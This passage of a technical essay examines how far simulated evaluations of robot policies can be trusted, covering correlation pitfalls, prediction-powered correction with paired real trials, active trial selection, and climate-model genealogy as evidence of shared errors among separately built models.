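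For the best policy, the simulator predicted that the toys would reduce success the least, the cloth more, and the new objects the most. The order was the same in the real trials, and the correlation between predicted and real success across the conditions was 0.86, which is a good result but covers only a handful of conditions. The simulator also predicted fairly well how the five versions would compare when the background changed or toys were added. Every version did badly with new objects, so there was little difference to predict. Three of the four changes mainly altered the camera image, not how the target object had to be handled. The simulator was weakest at contact, especially with small objects, and in one generated video an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was touching a different one. Each episode lasted only eight seconds.

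Ma and colleagues provide less direct evidence than the size of their study suggests. They chained 324,000 generated video segments into complete episodes of 20 to 30 segments, and annotators judged whether each episode ended as the real one had. They then checked which automatic measures of video quality correlated with accurate outcomes. Background steadiness correlated negatively (−0.45), because a video in which nothing moves gets an excellent score for steadiness. People building a simulator for evaluation therefore can't rely on how good its videos look.

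GigaWorld-1's headline gain of 14.9% over a strong general video model is an average across six such video measures, and one of them, semantic alignment, had a correlation of only 0.11 with accurate outcomes. For success rates, Ma and colleagues compared simulated and real results on four tasks, such as putting a banana in a basket, and on the steps within each task. The benchmark's policies were several versions of one model, GigaBrain, and the test tasks were familiar. GigaWorld-1 came closer to the real success rates than three entries from a public competition, which often predicted success where the real robot failed. Since this comparison runs across tasks, it mainly shows that the simulator can distinguish hard tasks from easy ones, whereas a developer choosing between policies needs it to rank them correctly within a task.

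### What a high correlation leaves open

Correlation measures how closely predicted and real success rates follow a straight line, which need not be the line where the two are equal. Suppose a simulator always predicts 10 percentage points plus half the real success rate. It predicts 55% for a policy that really succeeds 90% of the time, and 20% for one that really succeeds 20% of the time. The correlation is exactly 1, although the prediction for the better policy is 35 points too low.

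The correlation also depends heavily on which policies someone chose to test. Write the simulated success rate of a policy as $a + bT + e$, where $T$ is its real success rate, $a$ and $b$ are constants with $b$ positive, and $e$ is a random error unrelated to $T$. If the real rates have standard deviation $\sigma_T$ across the policies, and the errors have standard deviation $\sigma_e$, the expected correlation is roughly

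$$\frac{b\,\sigma_T}{\sqrt{b^2\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

The correlation does not depend on $a$, so it cannot reveal a constant bias. It also varies with the spread of the policies' scores. Suppose a simulator has no bias ($a = 0$, $b = 1$) and errors of 10 points. If the policies range from poor to excellent, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation is 0.89. If they are all late versions of one good policy, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the correlation for the same simulator is 0.29.

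If the errors are normally distributed and independent between policies, this simulator will put two policies that are 40 points apart in the wrong order about once in 400 comparisons. If they are only 3 points apart, it will be wrong 42% of the time. So a correlation near 0.9 across widely spaced policies is good evidence that a simulator can screen out the bad ones, but poor evidence that it can choose between the last two candidates, unless their errors are strongly correlated. More simulated trials would not help, because averaging them would not remove the 10-point error.

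Small numbers of policies add further uncertainty. RoboWorld's correlation of 0.901 for plain successes, measured across eight policies, has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.54 to 0.98 by the standard approximation. The interval for PlayWorld's correlation, across 18 policies, is 0.69 to 0.95. *BWM* (2026) lists correlations from 0.483 to 0.986 for six world models, each tested with five policies against a reference simulator. With so few policies, the gap between 0.978 and 0.986 means little. But the full range suggests that some world models rank policies far better than others, so evidence for one is not evidence for world models in general.

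A simulator that predicts results accurately for ordinary policies may still be inaccurate for policies trained inside it. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* warned that a policy might exploit a simulator's flaws, and Yin and colleagues saw it happen. In a world model built from demonstrations, some policies learned actions that scored well only because the model mispredicted their results, and real success fell. Training inside their play-based model worked much better, raising real success by up to 65%, which is strong evidence that the model got a lot right. But when training went on too long, simulated scores rose while the policy got worse on the robot. They suggest using real runs to decide when to stop. A developer who picks the few best of thousands of versions by simulated scores alone should expect a milder form of the same problem, because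 some of the top scores will be due to simulator errors.

### Knowledge from outside the local recordings

A more basic reply to the sceptic is that simulators also contain knowledge from outside their calibration data, so the data-processing inequality limits them less than it first appears to. The Gemini Robotics Team argues that learning from web video lets one system simulate many kinds of objects that builders would otherwise have to model one at a time. If a developer's robot recordings include no fallen bottles, the simulator may still have been trained on web video that shows thousands of them.

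This answer is sound for the laws in a physics engine. If two engines agree about a rolling bottle because both apply the correct law of rolling, sharing that law does no harm. But the law does not supply the friction value for a particular bottle and table. If both engines take that value from the same few recordings, the original objection still applies to it.

For a world model, the answer works only if the pre-training covers the condition under test and the model still uses what it learned there after adaptation to the robot. An experiment by Yin and colleagues shows that this can't be assumed. They started several world models from the same weights, already trained on general video and DROID. One then learned from six hours of expert demonstrations, and another from six hours of robot play. Their visual error was almost equal on clips of successful runs, at 0.084 and 0.082, but on missed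 grasps the play version's error was clearly lower, at 0.066 against 0.080. The most common error of the models trained on human-collected data was to show a success that had not occurred. General video surely contains many hands that fail to pick something up, but how well a model predicted missed grasps still depended on the data used to adapt it to the robot.

Ma and colleagues argue that general video does help, and that training on robot data alone can gradually erase what a model learned before. When they added internet and physics videos to the robot recordings used to adapt a small version of Wan, its average score rose from 0.565 to 0.614. But the gain came from photometric consistency, a measure of how stable the surfaces in a video look, which they had found misleading because a motionless video scores well on it. The average of the other six measures fell slightly, from 0.619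 to 0.612. Their comparison of base models is better evidence. After adaptation on the same data, Cosmos-Predict2.5, which had learned from robot and driving video, outscored a general-purpose model 11 times its size. The Gemini Robotics Team's trials with teacups and toy jeeps are stronger evidence still, because they compared predictions with real outcomes.

Simulators can share this outside knowledge, too. RoboWorld and GigaWorld-1 come from different teams, but both are built on Wan. PlayWorld has a different base model, but it shares DROID with RoboWorld. If Wan misrepresents how a nudged bottle rolls, both RoboWorld and GigaWorld-1 could inherit the mistake, and for the reasons the sceptic gives, their agreement about fallen bottles would be weak evidence. The Veo-based simulator has a separate base model, which should help, though that model also learned from web video and may well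 have seen some of the same clips.

The shared source is also harder to inspect. A developer can search her own robot recordings for fallen bottles in an afternoon, but she can't do the same for Wan or Veo. Ma and colleagues note that the original training data of large video models are usually unavailable. This may not matter if she only wants to know which of two policies clears upright bottles better, since an error in the base model will often affect both alike. But to judge whether either policy is safe around a fallen bottle, she has to rely on training videos she can't check.

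## The view that simulation needs fresh real trials to correct it

A developer who cannot search a video model's training data can still measure the model's errors by running some of her test cases both in the simulator and on the real robot, then comparing the outcomes. According to the third view, even a badly biased simulator is useful if she runs enough of these paired trials to measure its bias. It then matters much less that her five simulators learned from the same recordings, because she corrects their results with data from the real robot.

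### How the correction works

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual method for scientists who have many machine predictions and few real measurements. The method generalises the difference estimator, an older technique from survey statistics.

Suppose the developer wants to know how often her policy succeeds across the bottle arrangements that occur in a particular restaurant. She draws $N$ arrangements at random and runs them in the simulator. From the same population she draws a smaller number, $n$, and runs each of these both in the simulator and on the robot. Then she adds two averages:

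$$\hat{T} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_i - f(X_i)\bigr)$$

Here $f(X)$ is the simulated outcome of case $X$ (1 for success, 0 for failure), and $Y$ is the real outcome. The $\tilde{X}_j$ are the simulated-only cases, and the $X_i$ are the paired cases. The first average tends towards the simulator's success rate, including its bias. The second tends towards the real rate minus the simulator's rate, so the sum tends towards the real rate. This holds however bad the simulator is. If its outcomes were random coin tosses, the estimate would be noisier but still unbiased.

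The two averages come from separate cases, so their variances add:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{T}) = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{Y-f}^2}{n}$$

Real trials alone would give a variance of $\sigma_Y^2/n$. Simulated trials are easy to run, so $N$ can be large enough to make the first term negligible. The method then helps if the difference between real and simulated outcomes varies less than the real outcomes do.

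Take an invented example in which the policy succeeds in 82% of 2,000 simulated cases. The developer also runs 100 paired trials:

| | Real success | Real failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated success | 62 | 18 | 80 |
| Simulated failure | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

In the paired trials the simulator's estimate is 16 points too high, so she corrects 82% to 66%. The differences are −1 in 18 cases, +1 in two and 0 in the rest, with a variance of 0.174. The standard error of the corrected estimate is 4.3 points. The 100 real trials alone would have given 64% with a standard error of 4.8 points. Adding the 2,000 simulations improved the precision as much as about 27 more real trials would have.

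A better formula gets somewhat more out of the same data. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, give the simulator a weight $\lambda$ that depends on how well it predicts:

$$\hat{T}_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_j) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(X_i)\right)$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the original method, and setting $\lambda = 0$ uses only the real trials. The best weight is $\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y, f)}{(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}$. In the example it is about two-thirds, which gives an estimate of 65.3% with a standard error of 4.0 points. The simulations now add as much precision as about 43 more real trials would.

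Further simulation would add almost nothing. With the best weight and unlimited simulated cases, the variance falls to

$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2\,(1-\rho^2)}{n}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the simulated and real outcomes of the same case. In the example $\rho$ is 0.56, so 100 real trials can never be worth more than about 146. Making them worth 500 would take a correlation of 0.89.

Simulators with correlations above 0.9 in published comparisons don't necessarily meet that standard, because those figures compare the average success rates of different policies. The correction depends on predicting the outcomes of one policy's individual trials, which is much harder. Suppose a policy has a 64% chance of success in every trial. A simulator could reproduce that rate exactly without predicting which trials will fail, in which case its $\rho$ would be zero and it would save no real trials.

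*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas a developer can use to plan how many real trials she needs. They reduce to the ordinary sample-size formulas when the predictions carry no information. But she also has to estimate the best weight for the predictions from her real trials, which makes the result somewhat less precise if she has few of them. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Free Lunch* that the weighted method beats real trials alone only if the correlation between predictions and real results exceeds a threshold that depends on the number of real trials.

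For the estimate to be unbiased, the paired and simulated-only cases must be random draws from the same population, and the simulator must not have been fitted to the paired trials. If the developer adjusted her simulator until it matched the real success rate of 64% on the 100 paired cases, the measured bias would be zero, and the estimate would be the adjusted simulator's success rate on the other 2,000 cases. Real trials used to calibrate the simulator therefore can't also be used to correct it. Climate and crop modellers hold back some observations for much the same reason.

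All of this applies beyond robots. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) applies the same correction to language models that answer surveys in place of people. For a customer-service agent, a paired trial would run the same task once with a human customer and once with a simulated one.

### Results on real robots

The savings so far are modest. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* tests its version of the method, SureSim, with a robot arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. The team made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and placed it in a physics engine. They then evaluated two policies. One had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and the team tested whether it could do the same with other objects. The other was π0, a general-purpose policy that they had trained further to put seven kinds of object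 into a box.

Each evaluation used 60 paired trials. For the tomato policy, each trial was the average score for one object placed in five positions, so 60 trials took 300 runs on the robot. Averaging made sense because a single run of a partly random policy is hard to predict. The team also used the same random seeds in both settings and simulated each starting position from 20 slightly shifted points.

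| Policy and positions | Extra simulated trials | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 700 | about 0.7 | over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 2,100 | 0.59 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | 2,100 | −0.05 | none |

For the tomato policy, the average 90% confidence interval narrowed by 14%, from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The large-sample formula predicts a reduction of about 25%. The difference is probably because the team used more cautious intervals, which are valid for any number of trials.

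Simulation did not help in the last row. In the three easier positions, π0 scored 0.98 on average in reality, so its real scores hardly varied, and the difference between real and simulated scores varied about twice as much. Simulation therefore added nothing useful about a policy that almost always succeeded, and this was visible because the intervals did not narrow. If five simulators agreed because they shared an error, their agreement would not reveal the problem.

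SureSim's experiments also did not strictly meet the sampling condition. The team had no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models, so they drew the extra simulated objects from a different repository, after removing kinds with no counterpart among the real ones. In the test with four positions, π0's average simulated score was 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the extra ones, which lowers the corrected estimate by nearly 0.05. This shift is legitimate if the two collections differ only by chance. If the extra objects were systematically harder, the shift is an error that the paired trials cannot remove, because they measure the gap between simulation and reality only for the real objects.

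*Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar procedure, called hybrid evaluation, in its benchmark for precise manipulation. A laboratory scans its workspace with a phone, and software turns the scan into a simulated scene. The benchmark prescribes the cases and randomly selects which to run on the robot, so laboratories cannot choose convenient ones. The researchers tried the procedure on the task of grasping an E-shaped block. For π0 and its successor π0.5, they ran 1,000 simulations, three separate sets of 20 paired trials, and 300 further real trials as a reference.

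For π0.5, the three sets of real trials gave success rates of 75%, 55% and 75%. After correction, the estimates were 70%, 66% and 71%, against a reference of 65%. The standard deviation between sets fell from 11.5 to 2.6 points for π0.5 and from 5.8 to 2.9 points for π0.

The outcomes of the paired trials don't support that gain, which looks much larger than SureSim's. For π0.5, 12 of the 60 pairs succeeded only in reality and seven only in simulation, so the differences have a variance of 0.31, compared with 0.22 for the real outcomes alone. With 20 pairs, the formula gives the corrected estimate a standard error of about 12 points, compared with 10 from real trials alone. For π0 the variances are 0.25 and 0.24, so the correction should make almost no difference. Three estimates per policy are too few to outweigh this calculation. Given the correlations in these pairs, even the best weights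 would make an estimate from 20 real trials only as precise as one from about 22 for π0.5 and 26 for π0.

### What the correction does not cover

The guarantee applies only to the population from which the developer drew her real trials. If those trials used only upright bottles, the corrected 66% is a success rate for upright bottles and doesn't measure success with fallen ones, however many of those she simulates.

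She can adjust for some differences between her trials and the place where the robot will work. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended their original method to this case by weighting each trial according to how much more often its condition occurs in the new setting. If fallen bottles make up 2% of the trials but 10% of the arrangements in the restaurant, each trial with a fallen bottle counts five times. This assumes that the policy does equally well with a given arrangement in both places. The method also needs some trials with fallen bottles. In 100 trials, she would expect two, with a 13% chance of none. If her sampling excludes fallen bottles, their weight is undefined because it would require dividing 10% by zero.

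A corrected average can still hide rare faults. If 2% of the bottles have fallen over and the policy drops every one, that lowers the average by at most 2 percentage points, about half the standard error in the example. A developer who cares about fallen bottles needs a separate estimate for them, based on separate paired trials.

A second simulator cannot replace the robot in correcting the first, because the two simulators share an error. In the earlier notation, simulator $i$'s estimate is $T + c + e_i$, where $c$ is the error common to all the simulators. If the developer corrects simulator 1 with "paired trials" in simulator 2, simulator 1's bias cancels and she is left with $T + c + e_2$. Only the robot's outcomes are free of $c$. Running all five simulators may still reduce the number of real trials she needs, if their combined verdict predicts individual real outcomes better than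 any one of them does, but she would need real trials to find out. *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (2025) likewise warns that correlations between simulation and reality guarantee nothing about real performance.

Rare failures are the hardest limit to get around. Every real failure is of a kind that the simulator also shows or of a kind that it misses. Let $q$ be the probability that a case fails in reality but passes in simulation. Then

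$$P(\text{real failure}) \le P(\text{simulated failure}) + q$$

Millions of simulations can show that the first term on the right is tiny, but only real trials can bound $q$. By the earlier calculation for clean trials, 300 paired trials without a missed failure give an upper bound on $q$ of about 1%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 real trials, as many as she would have needed without a simulator. At 2.4 minutes of human work per trial, that is 120 hours.

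The variance formula can hide this problem. Suppose the policy succeeds in all 300 paired trials, both in simulation and in reality. Every difference is zero, so the estimated variance is zero and the formula gives the correction no uncertainty. But if the simulator missed a failure that occurs once in 200 cases, these results would still occur 22% of the time. Intervals designed for small samples, such as SureSim's, avoid this mistake, but they remain wide enough to allow for failures that a few hundred real trials could easily miss.

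### Choosing which cases to run on the robot

People who favour the method can reply that the bound on rare failures applies to all other evidence too. If real trials are scarce, it makes sense to run them where the simulator is most likely to be wrong. SureSim's developers propose this as future work, and other robotics researchers already select which real trials to run. For example, *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) selects camera viewpoints, table heights and object positions for real tests, with a limit of 100 trials.

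Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, showed how to do this without biasing the estimate. The developer simulates $N$ cases and gives each case $i$ a probability $\pi_i$ of a real trial, which is higher where she expects a larger error. Her estimate is

$$\hat{T} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(X_i) + \frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\bigl(Y_i - f(X_i)\bigr)\right]$$

where $\xi_i$ is 1 if she runs the case on the robot and 0 if she doesn't. Dividing by $\pi_i$ makes up for the uneven selection. A case with a one-in-20 chance of a real trial stands for 20 cases like it. The estimate is unbiased as long as every case has some chance of selection, and it is most precise when $\pi_i$ is proportional to the typical size of the simulator's error. In experiments on surveys, census data and proteins, the method saved up to 80% or more of the measurements that classical methods needed.

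The developer doesn't know the size of the error in advance, but disagreement between her simulators seems a natural guide to it. If the AI passes a case in three simulators and fails it in two, at least two of the simulators are wrong. Suppose the simulators disagree on 400 of 2,000 cases, and she uses the majority result as $f$. She can run 100 real trials. She runs about 92 of them on the disputed cases and selects each of the 1,600 undisputed cases for a trial with a probability of one in 200, which adds about eight more.

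This works well if the simulators are nearly always right when they agree. But suppose that 160 of the undisputed cases pass in all five simulators and fail on the robot. There is a 45% chance that her eight or so trials include none of the 160, in which case the estimate will be about 8 points too high and nothing in her results will reveal the error. If the trials include one, it represents 200 cases and lowers the estimate by 10 points. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but someone who runs the test once can't rely on that average.

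In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) observed this kind of failure in a survey of voters. They trained a predictor on little data, so its uncertainty scores were unreliable, and choosing respondents by those scores gave worse estimates than choosing them at random. Their remedy is to mix the two methods, in proportions that depend on how well the scores track the real errors. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) address the same weakness by learning a smoother selection rule from the data.

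An equal mixture would give the developer about 56 trials on disputed cases and 44 on undisputed ones. Her chance of missing all 160 wrong cases falls to about 1%, and each one she finds moves the estimate by less than 2 points. She loses some precision on the disputed cases, but the trade seems clearly worthwhile when the simulators share their training data.

Mixing in random trials protects her against common errors the simulators share, but it does little about rare ones. If only 10 of the 2,000 cases contain a fallen bottle, and all five simulators pass them, there is a 76% chance that the mixed selection includes none of the 10. The simulators' agreement gives her no reason to check those cases, but they may agree only because none of them learned from a recording of a fallen bottle. If she suspects this, she should tip some bottles over and run those cases on the robot.

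## Do differently built models make the same errors? Evidence from climate science

The sceptical view depends on how strongly the errors of different simulators correlate, and nobody can determine that from the simulators' results alone. Climate scientists can measure this correlation in their own models, at least for recent decades, because they have observations to compare the models with. Those models come from dozens of institutes, so they offer a good test of whether separately built models make independent errors.

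### Shared code and shared data

A climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into boxes and computes how air, water and heat move between them. Clouds and many other features are smaller than a box, so modellers approximate their combined effect with formulas called parameterisations.

Institutes often borrow such code, and sometimes a whole atmosphere or ocean. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017) gives examples from 37 models in CMIP5, the fifth phase of the international comparison project. The Beijing Climate Center's models use the ocean model MOM4, as do two models from the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory in the United States. Norway's NorESM1 models are closely related to CESM1, from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research. To get a set of models that differ from one another by about the same amount, the paper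 keeps one model per institute and, where possible, only one with any given major component.

Some overlap between models is harmless. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (2020) points out that models should resemble each other wherever the physics is well understood. Abramowitz and colleagues doubt that sharing the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow, makes models dependent on each other in a worrying way. Sharing code does more harm when the code is an approximation that observations only loosely constrain, such as a cloud scheme.

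Shared data enter climate models mainly through tuning, which Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues (2017) describe in *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning*. Most parameterisations contain numbers that nobody knows exactly, and modellers adjust them until the whole model matches chosen aspects of the observed climate. They usually prioritise getting the flows of radiation right, mostly by adjusting the cloud settings.

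It is less clear how far other observations shape the models. *Climate modelers open up their black boxes to scrutiny* (Curry, 2016) quotes modellers who thought that a model unable to reproduce 20th-century warming would probably never be published. They wrote that once they know of a dataset, they "invariably make decisions in the model development on the basis of the results". A post on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, reports that in its author's experience most groups do not tune precisely to the 20th-century trend. Both accounts can be true, because if groups keep only the versions that match the record, the remaining models will fit it even if nobody adjusted a parameter for that purpose.

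A mistake in shared code carries into every model that uses the code, including its forecasts of conditions that nobody has observed, whereas shared data make models agree mainly under the conditions the data cover. Suppose that a model's warming is its sensitivity to heating multiplied by the net heating, which is the heating from greenhouse gases minus the cooling from air pollution. One model warms by 0.5 °C for each watt per square metre and has a past net heating of 1.6 watts per square metre. Another warms by 0.8 °C for each watt per square metre, but assumes more cooling from pollution and so has a past net heating of only 1.0. Both reproduce a past warming of 0.8 °C. If the pollution later clears and the net heating reaches 4 watts per square metre in both models, the first predicts 2.0 °C of warming and the second 3.2 °C.

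The numbers are invented, but Abramowitz and colleagues warn of the same problem. Two models can behave alike in today's climate because their developers compared them with the same observations, yet have very different sensitivities. In that case, the forecasts at least differ visibly. Models that also share the questionable code may give the same wrong forecast, as the five teams with the frictionless machine did.

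### Counting the effective models

Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, asked how many independent models the 24 in CMIP3, the project's third phase, amounted to. They averaged each model's simulated climate over 1979 to 1999 for 35 quantities, including air temperature, rainfall, cloud cover, winds and the saltiness of the sea, in each of the four seasons. At every point $n$ on a grid, they subtracted the observed average $o_n$ from model $m$'s value $f_{n,m}$ and divided by the observed standard deviation $\sigma_n$:

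$$e_{n,m} = \frac{f_{n,m} - o_n}{\sigma_n}$$

This gives a map of each model's errors for each quantity. Dividing by $\sigma_n$ stops the tropics, where rainfall is heavy and variable, from dominating the rainfall maps.

The models' error maps were similar. For rainfall from December to February, the correlation between each model's map and the average of all 24 ranged from 0.52 for the most unusual model to 0.81 for the most typical. Between pairs of models, the average correlation was roughly 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the quantity. Pennell and Reichler then removed from each map the part that matched the average error, which is roughly the common error $c$ of the earlier equations, to see whether the models had anything else in common.

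To turn the correlations into a number of models, they put them in a table with one row and one column per model and computed the table's eigenvalues, $\lambda_i$. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the variation among the maps lies along one pattern that is uncorrelated with the others. The effective number of models is then

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

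If no two maps are correlated, all 24 eigenvalues equal 1 and the formula gives $24^2/24 = 24$. If all the maps are identical, one eigenvalue is 24 and the others are zero, so the formula gives 1. Two models whose maps have a correlation of 0.5 have eigenvalues of 1.5 and 0.5 and count as 1.6 models.

With the average error removed, the 24 models were equivalent to about 7.5 independent models. A second method, based on correlations between places rather than between models, gave about 9. With the average error kept in, the eigenvalue formula gave only three to four. This lower figure matters most to the developer with five passes, because the error that would mislead her is one that all her simulators share.

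Even that figure is generous for some purposes. The eigenvalues of a correlation table always add up to the number of models, $M$, and their squares add up to the sum of all the squared correlations in the table. The formula is therefore the same as

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{1 + (M-1)\,\overline{r^2}}$$

where $\overline{r^2}$ is the average squared correlation between different models. The earlier formula, for the precision of an average, has $r$ in place of the square. If every pair of the 24 had a correlation of 0.5, they would count as 3.6 models here, but their average would be only as precise as that of 1.9 independent ones.

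The models may have less in common, beyond their average error, than the figure of 7.5 suggests. Pennell and Reichler found their methods reliable on artificial data, but they also found that smooth maps, such as those of temperature high in the atmosphere, gave the lowest numbers. Across the 35 quantities, the results ranged from about 3 to 15. Smooth maps have few independent features, so two of them can easily resemble each other by chance. Chance correlations do not cancel once they are squared. Unrelated maps with about 11 independent features each would have an average squared correlation of 0.1, which is enough to lower the result for 24 models to 7.3.

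Shared code explained little of the similarity in the models' errors. After removing the average error, Pennell and Reichler found nine pairs of models with correlations above 0.28, and each pair came from the same institute or shared code. But when they dropped six of these near-duplicates, the effective number of models rose by less than 10%. They suspect that much of the remaining similarity arises because modellers everywhere choose similar resolutions, numerical methods and parameterisations. Some of it may also come from the observations, since any error in those counts as an error in all 24 models.

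A developer could thus remove every simulator with a borrowed component, and the remaining simulators could still share a large error. Adding more simulators of the same kind would also help little. Pennell and Reichler estimated that a 25th climate model would have added 1% to 1.5% to the information in the ensemble, compared with 4.2% if the models had been independent.

### Family trees

Abramowitz and colleagues describe two attempts to work out which models are related. In 2013 Knutti and colleagues grouped models purely by their output, using the patterns of surface temperature and rainfall in runs without any change in greenhouse gases. The resulting tree largely matched what people knew about shared components. In 2018 Boé counted how many of four major components (atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice) each pair of models shared, then checked how similar their results were. Sharing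 even one identical component made the results measurably more similar, and no component mattered more than the others. However, he had to rely on version numbers to decide which components were identical, and institutes do not number their versions consistently.

In *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, Kuma et al. (2023) traced the ancestry of climate models' code through the published literature. They covered 167 models, 114 of which had taken part in CMIP, and found 12 main families. They focused on atmospheric physics because clouds are thought to cause most of the uncertainty about climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide (Stanley, 2023, *Family trees clarify relationships among climate models*). Models with common code tend to have similar sensitivities and therefore similar forecasts of surface temperature,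 according to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium's summary of the study, *Climate model genealogy and its relationship to modelled climate properties* (2024).

Some model families have grown quickly. In *Supplement for ‘Climate model code genealogy’*, Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022) count three configurations from the CCM family in CMIP3, 17 in CMIP5 and 32 in CMIP6.

Merrifield, Brunner and colleagues, in *Climate model Selection by Independence, Performance, and Spread*, looked for families of models by comparing their maps of average surface temperature and air pressure for 1905 to 2005. Modellers have rarely tuned their models to the absolute values of either, so similar maps are more likely to come from shared construction than from shared data. The 37 named models in CMIP6 fell into 19 groups, while the 29 in the older CMIP5 fell into 20.

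One family consists of five models that use the same atmosphere component from Britain's Met Office, including one model from Australia and one from South Korea. But shared components did not always predict similarity. Two Japanese models, MIROC6 and MIROC-ES2L, share an atmosphere component but differed from each other more than most unrelated models did. Models from two French institutes formed a family despite having different atmosphere components, perhaps because the institutes collaborate or because their ocean components are similar. Developers can often compile only a list of the parts their simulators share, and judging similarity from such a list would have given the wrong answer in both cases.

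### What duplicates do to a forecast

Merrifield and colleagues also examined how the families affect estimates of climate sensitivity. They randomly chose one model from each family, added all the models that belong to no family, and repeated this 10,000 times.

| CMIP6 climate sensitivity, °C | One vote per named model | One vote per family |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 3.00 | 2.85 |
| Median | 3.87 | 3.44 |
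| Upper quartile | 4.72 | 4.29 |

Accounting for model families lowered the median sensitivity in CMIP6 by 0.43 °C, because the families happened to contain many of the more sensitive models. In CMIP5, where the duplicates were spread more evenly, the median fell by only 0.11 °C. The adjustment removed over 60% of the difference between the two medians, so much of the apparent rise in sensitivity between generations came from a change in which models had duplicates.

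Giving each family of models one vote is not obviously fairer than giving each model one vote. An institute may adopt another's atmosphere model because it is good, so large families could deserve more weight, and Merrifield and colleagues stress that their grouping does not indicate quality. They also had to choose how similar two models must be to belong to the same family. Still, copying a model does not test it again. If the original is too sensitive, its copies probably are too, and any evidence of its quality would exist without them.

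Duplicates can matter more when a forecast is compared with a threshold. In *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature*, Sansom, Cummins and colleagues (2022) estimated the chance that warming will exceed 2 °C in 2100 under a moderate-emissions scenario. They fitted a simple model of the planet's heat balance to each climate model, used the spread of the fitted parameters as their initial estimate for the real planet, and updated it with 170 years of observed temperatures. The estimated chance was 72% using 13 climate models chosen to have few components in common, and 85% using all 24 models that had the necessary data.

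Sansom and colleagues attribute the rise to repeated models, but the comparison does not isolate their effect. The 11 extra models include close variants of models among the 13, such as a second version of the German MPI-ESM, but also models with no close relative in that group. The median forecast of warming by the end of the century, measured from 1986–2005, rose only from 1.5 °C to 1.6 °C. The probability changed so much because the forecast for 2100 lies close to 2 °C. Similarly, if a robot must reach a 90% success rate and the simulators' estimate is about 90%, a small change in that estimate could greatly change the probability that the robot meets the requirement.

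The 170 years of real observations did not prevent this, because they contain too little information to determine the parameters that control long-term warming. Where real data are weak, the choice of models has more influence on the answer.

### What "independent" should mean

Annan and Hargreaves object to the whole idea of counting effective models. If the errors of 19 CMIP3 models were independent and centred on zero, their average would already give the true climate sensitivity as 3.2 °C, plus or minus 0.3, with 95% confidence. Scientists could then narrow that range indefinitely by building more models, without learning anything new about the climate. Pennell and Reichler's estimate of eight effective models would make the range of the CMIP3 models, 2.1 to 4.4 °C, a 99% interval for the true value, which Annan and Hargreaves found too confident.

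Pennell and Reichler calculated that estimate after removing the average error. With that error kept in, their result was three or four independent models, which would make the same range a 75% or 88% interval, and that is much less startling. But a number derived from maps of the recent climate may not apply to sensitivity at all. Annan and Hargreaves also object, more fundamentally, that such calculations treat the models as scattered around the truth, whereas the average of a climate ensemble does not converge on the observations as more models are added.

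They propose two other meanings of independence. Under both, two models are independent if knowing one's results would not help a researcher predict the other's, given what she already knows about the ensemble.

In one thought experiment, a researcher has the results of all the climate models without their names and has to guess which set belongs to MIROC, a Japanese model. She then sees the labelled results of MRI, another Japanese model. If she now favours the unnamed results that look most like MRI's, she considers the two models dependent. If her guess doesn't change, she considers them independent.

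Annan and Hargreaves tried this with nine pairs of models, each pair from the same institute. For each pair, they ranked 24 unnamed sets of results by their distance from the named partner's results. They gave the nearest set the highest probability, the second nearest half as much, the third nearest a third as much, and so on. The correct set received a typical probability of 0.09, compared with the roughly 0.04 that a researcher who knew nothing about the links would give each set.

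In the other version, the researcher knows only the average and spread of the ensemble and has to predict a new model's results. Her natural guess is the average. If she can do better by moving the guess towards the results of another model from the same institute, the two models are dependent. Moving it 40% of the way reduced the error by about 10%.

These definitions are precise and testable, but they detect duplicate models rather than shared errors. Annan and Hargreaves say that the definitions don't use observations of the real climate. A set of models could pass both tests and still be wrong about the same thing. The definitions also depend on what the researcher knows, so someone who knows of no links between models has to call them independent. That rule would be dangerous for a developer who cannot see what data went into her video generators.

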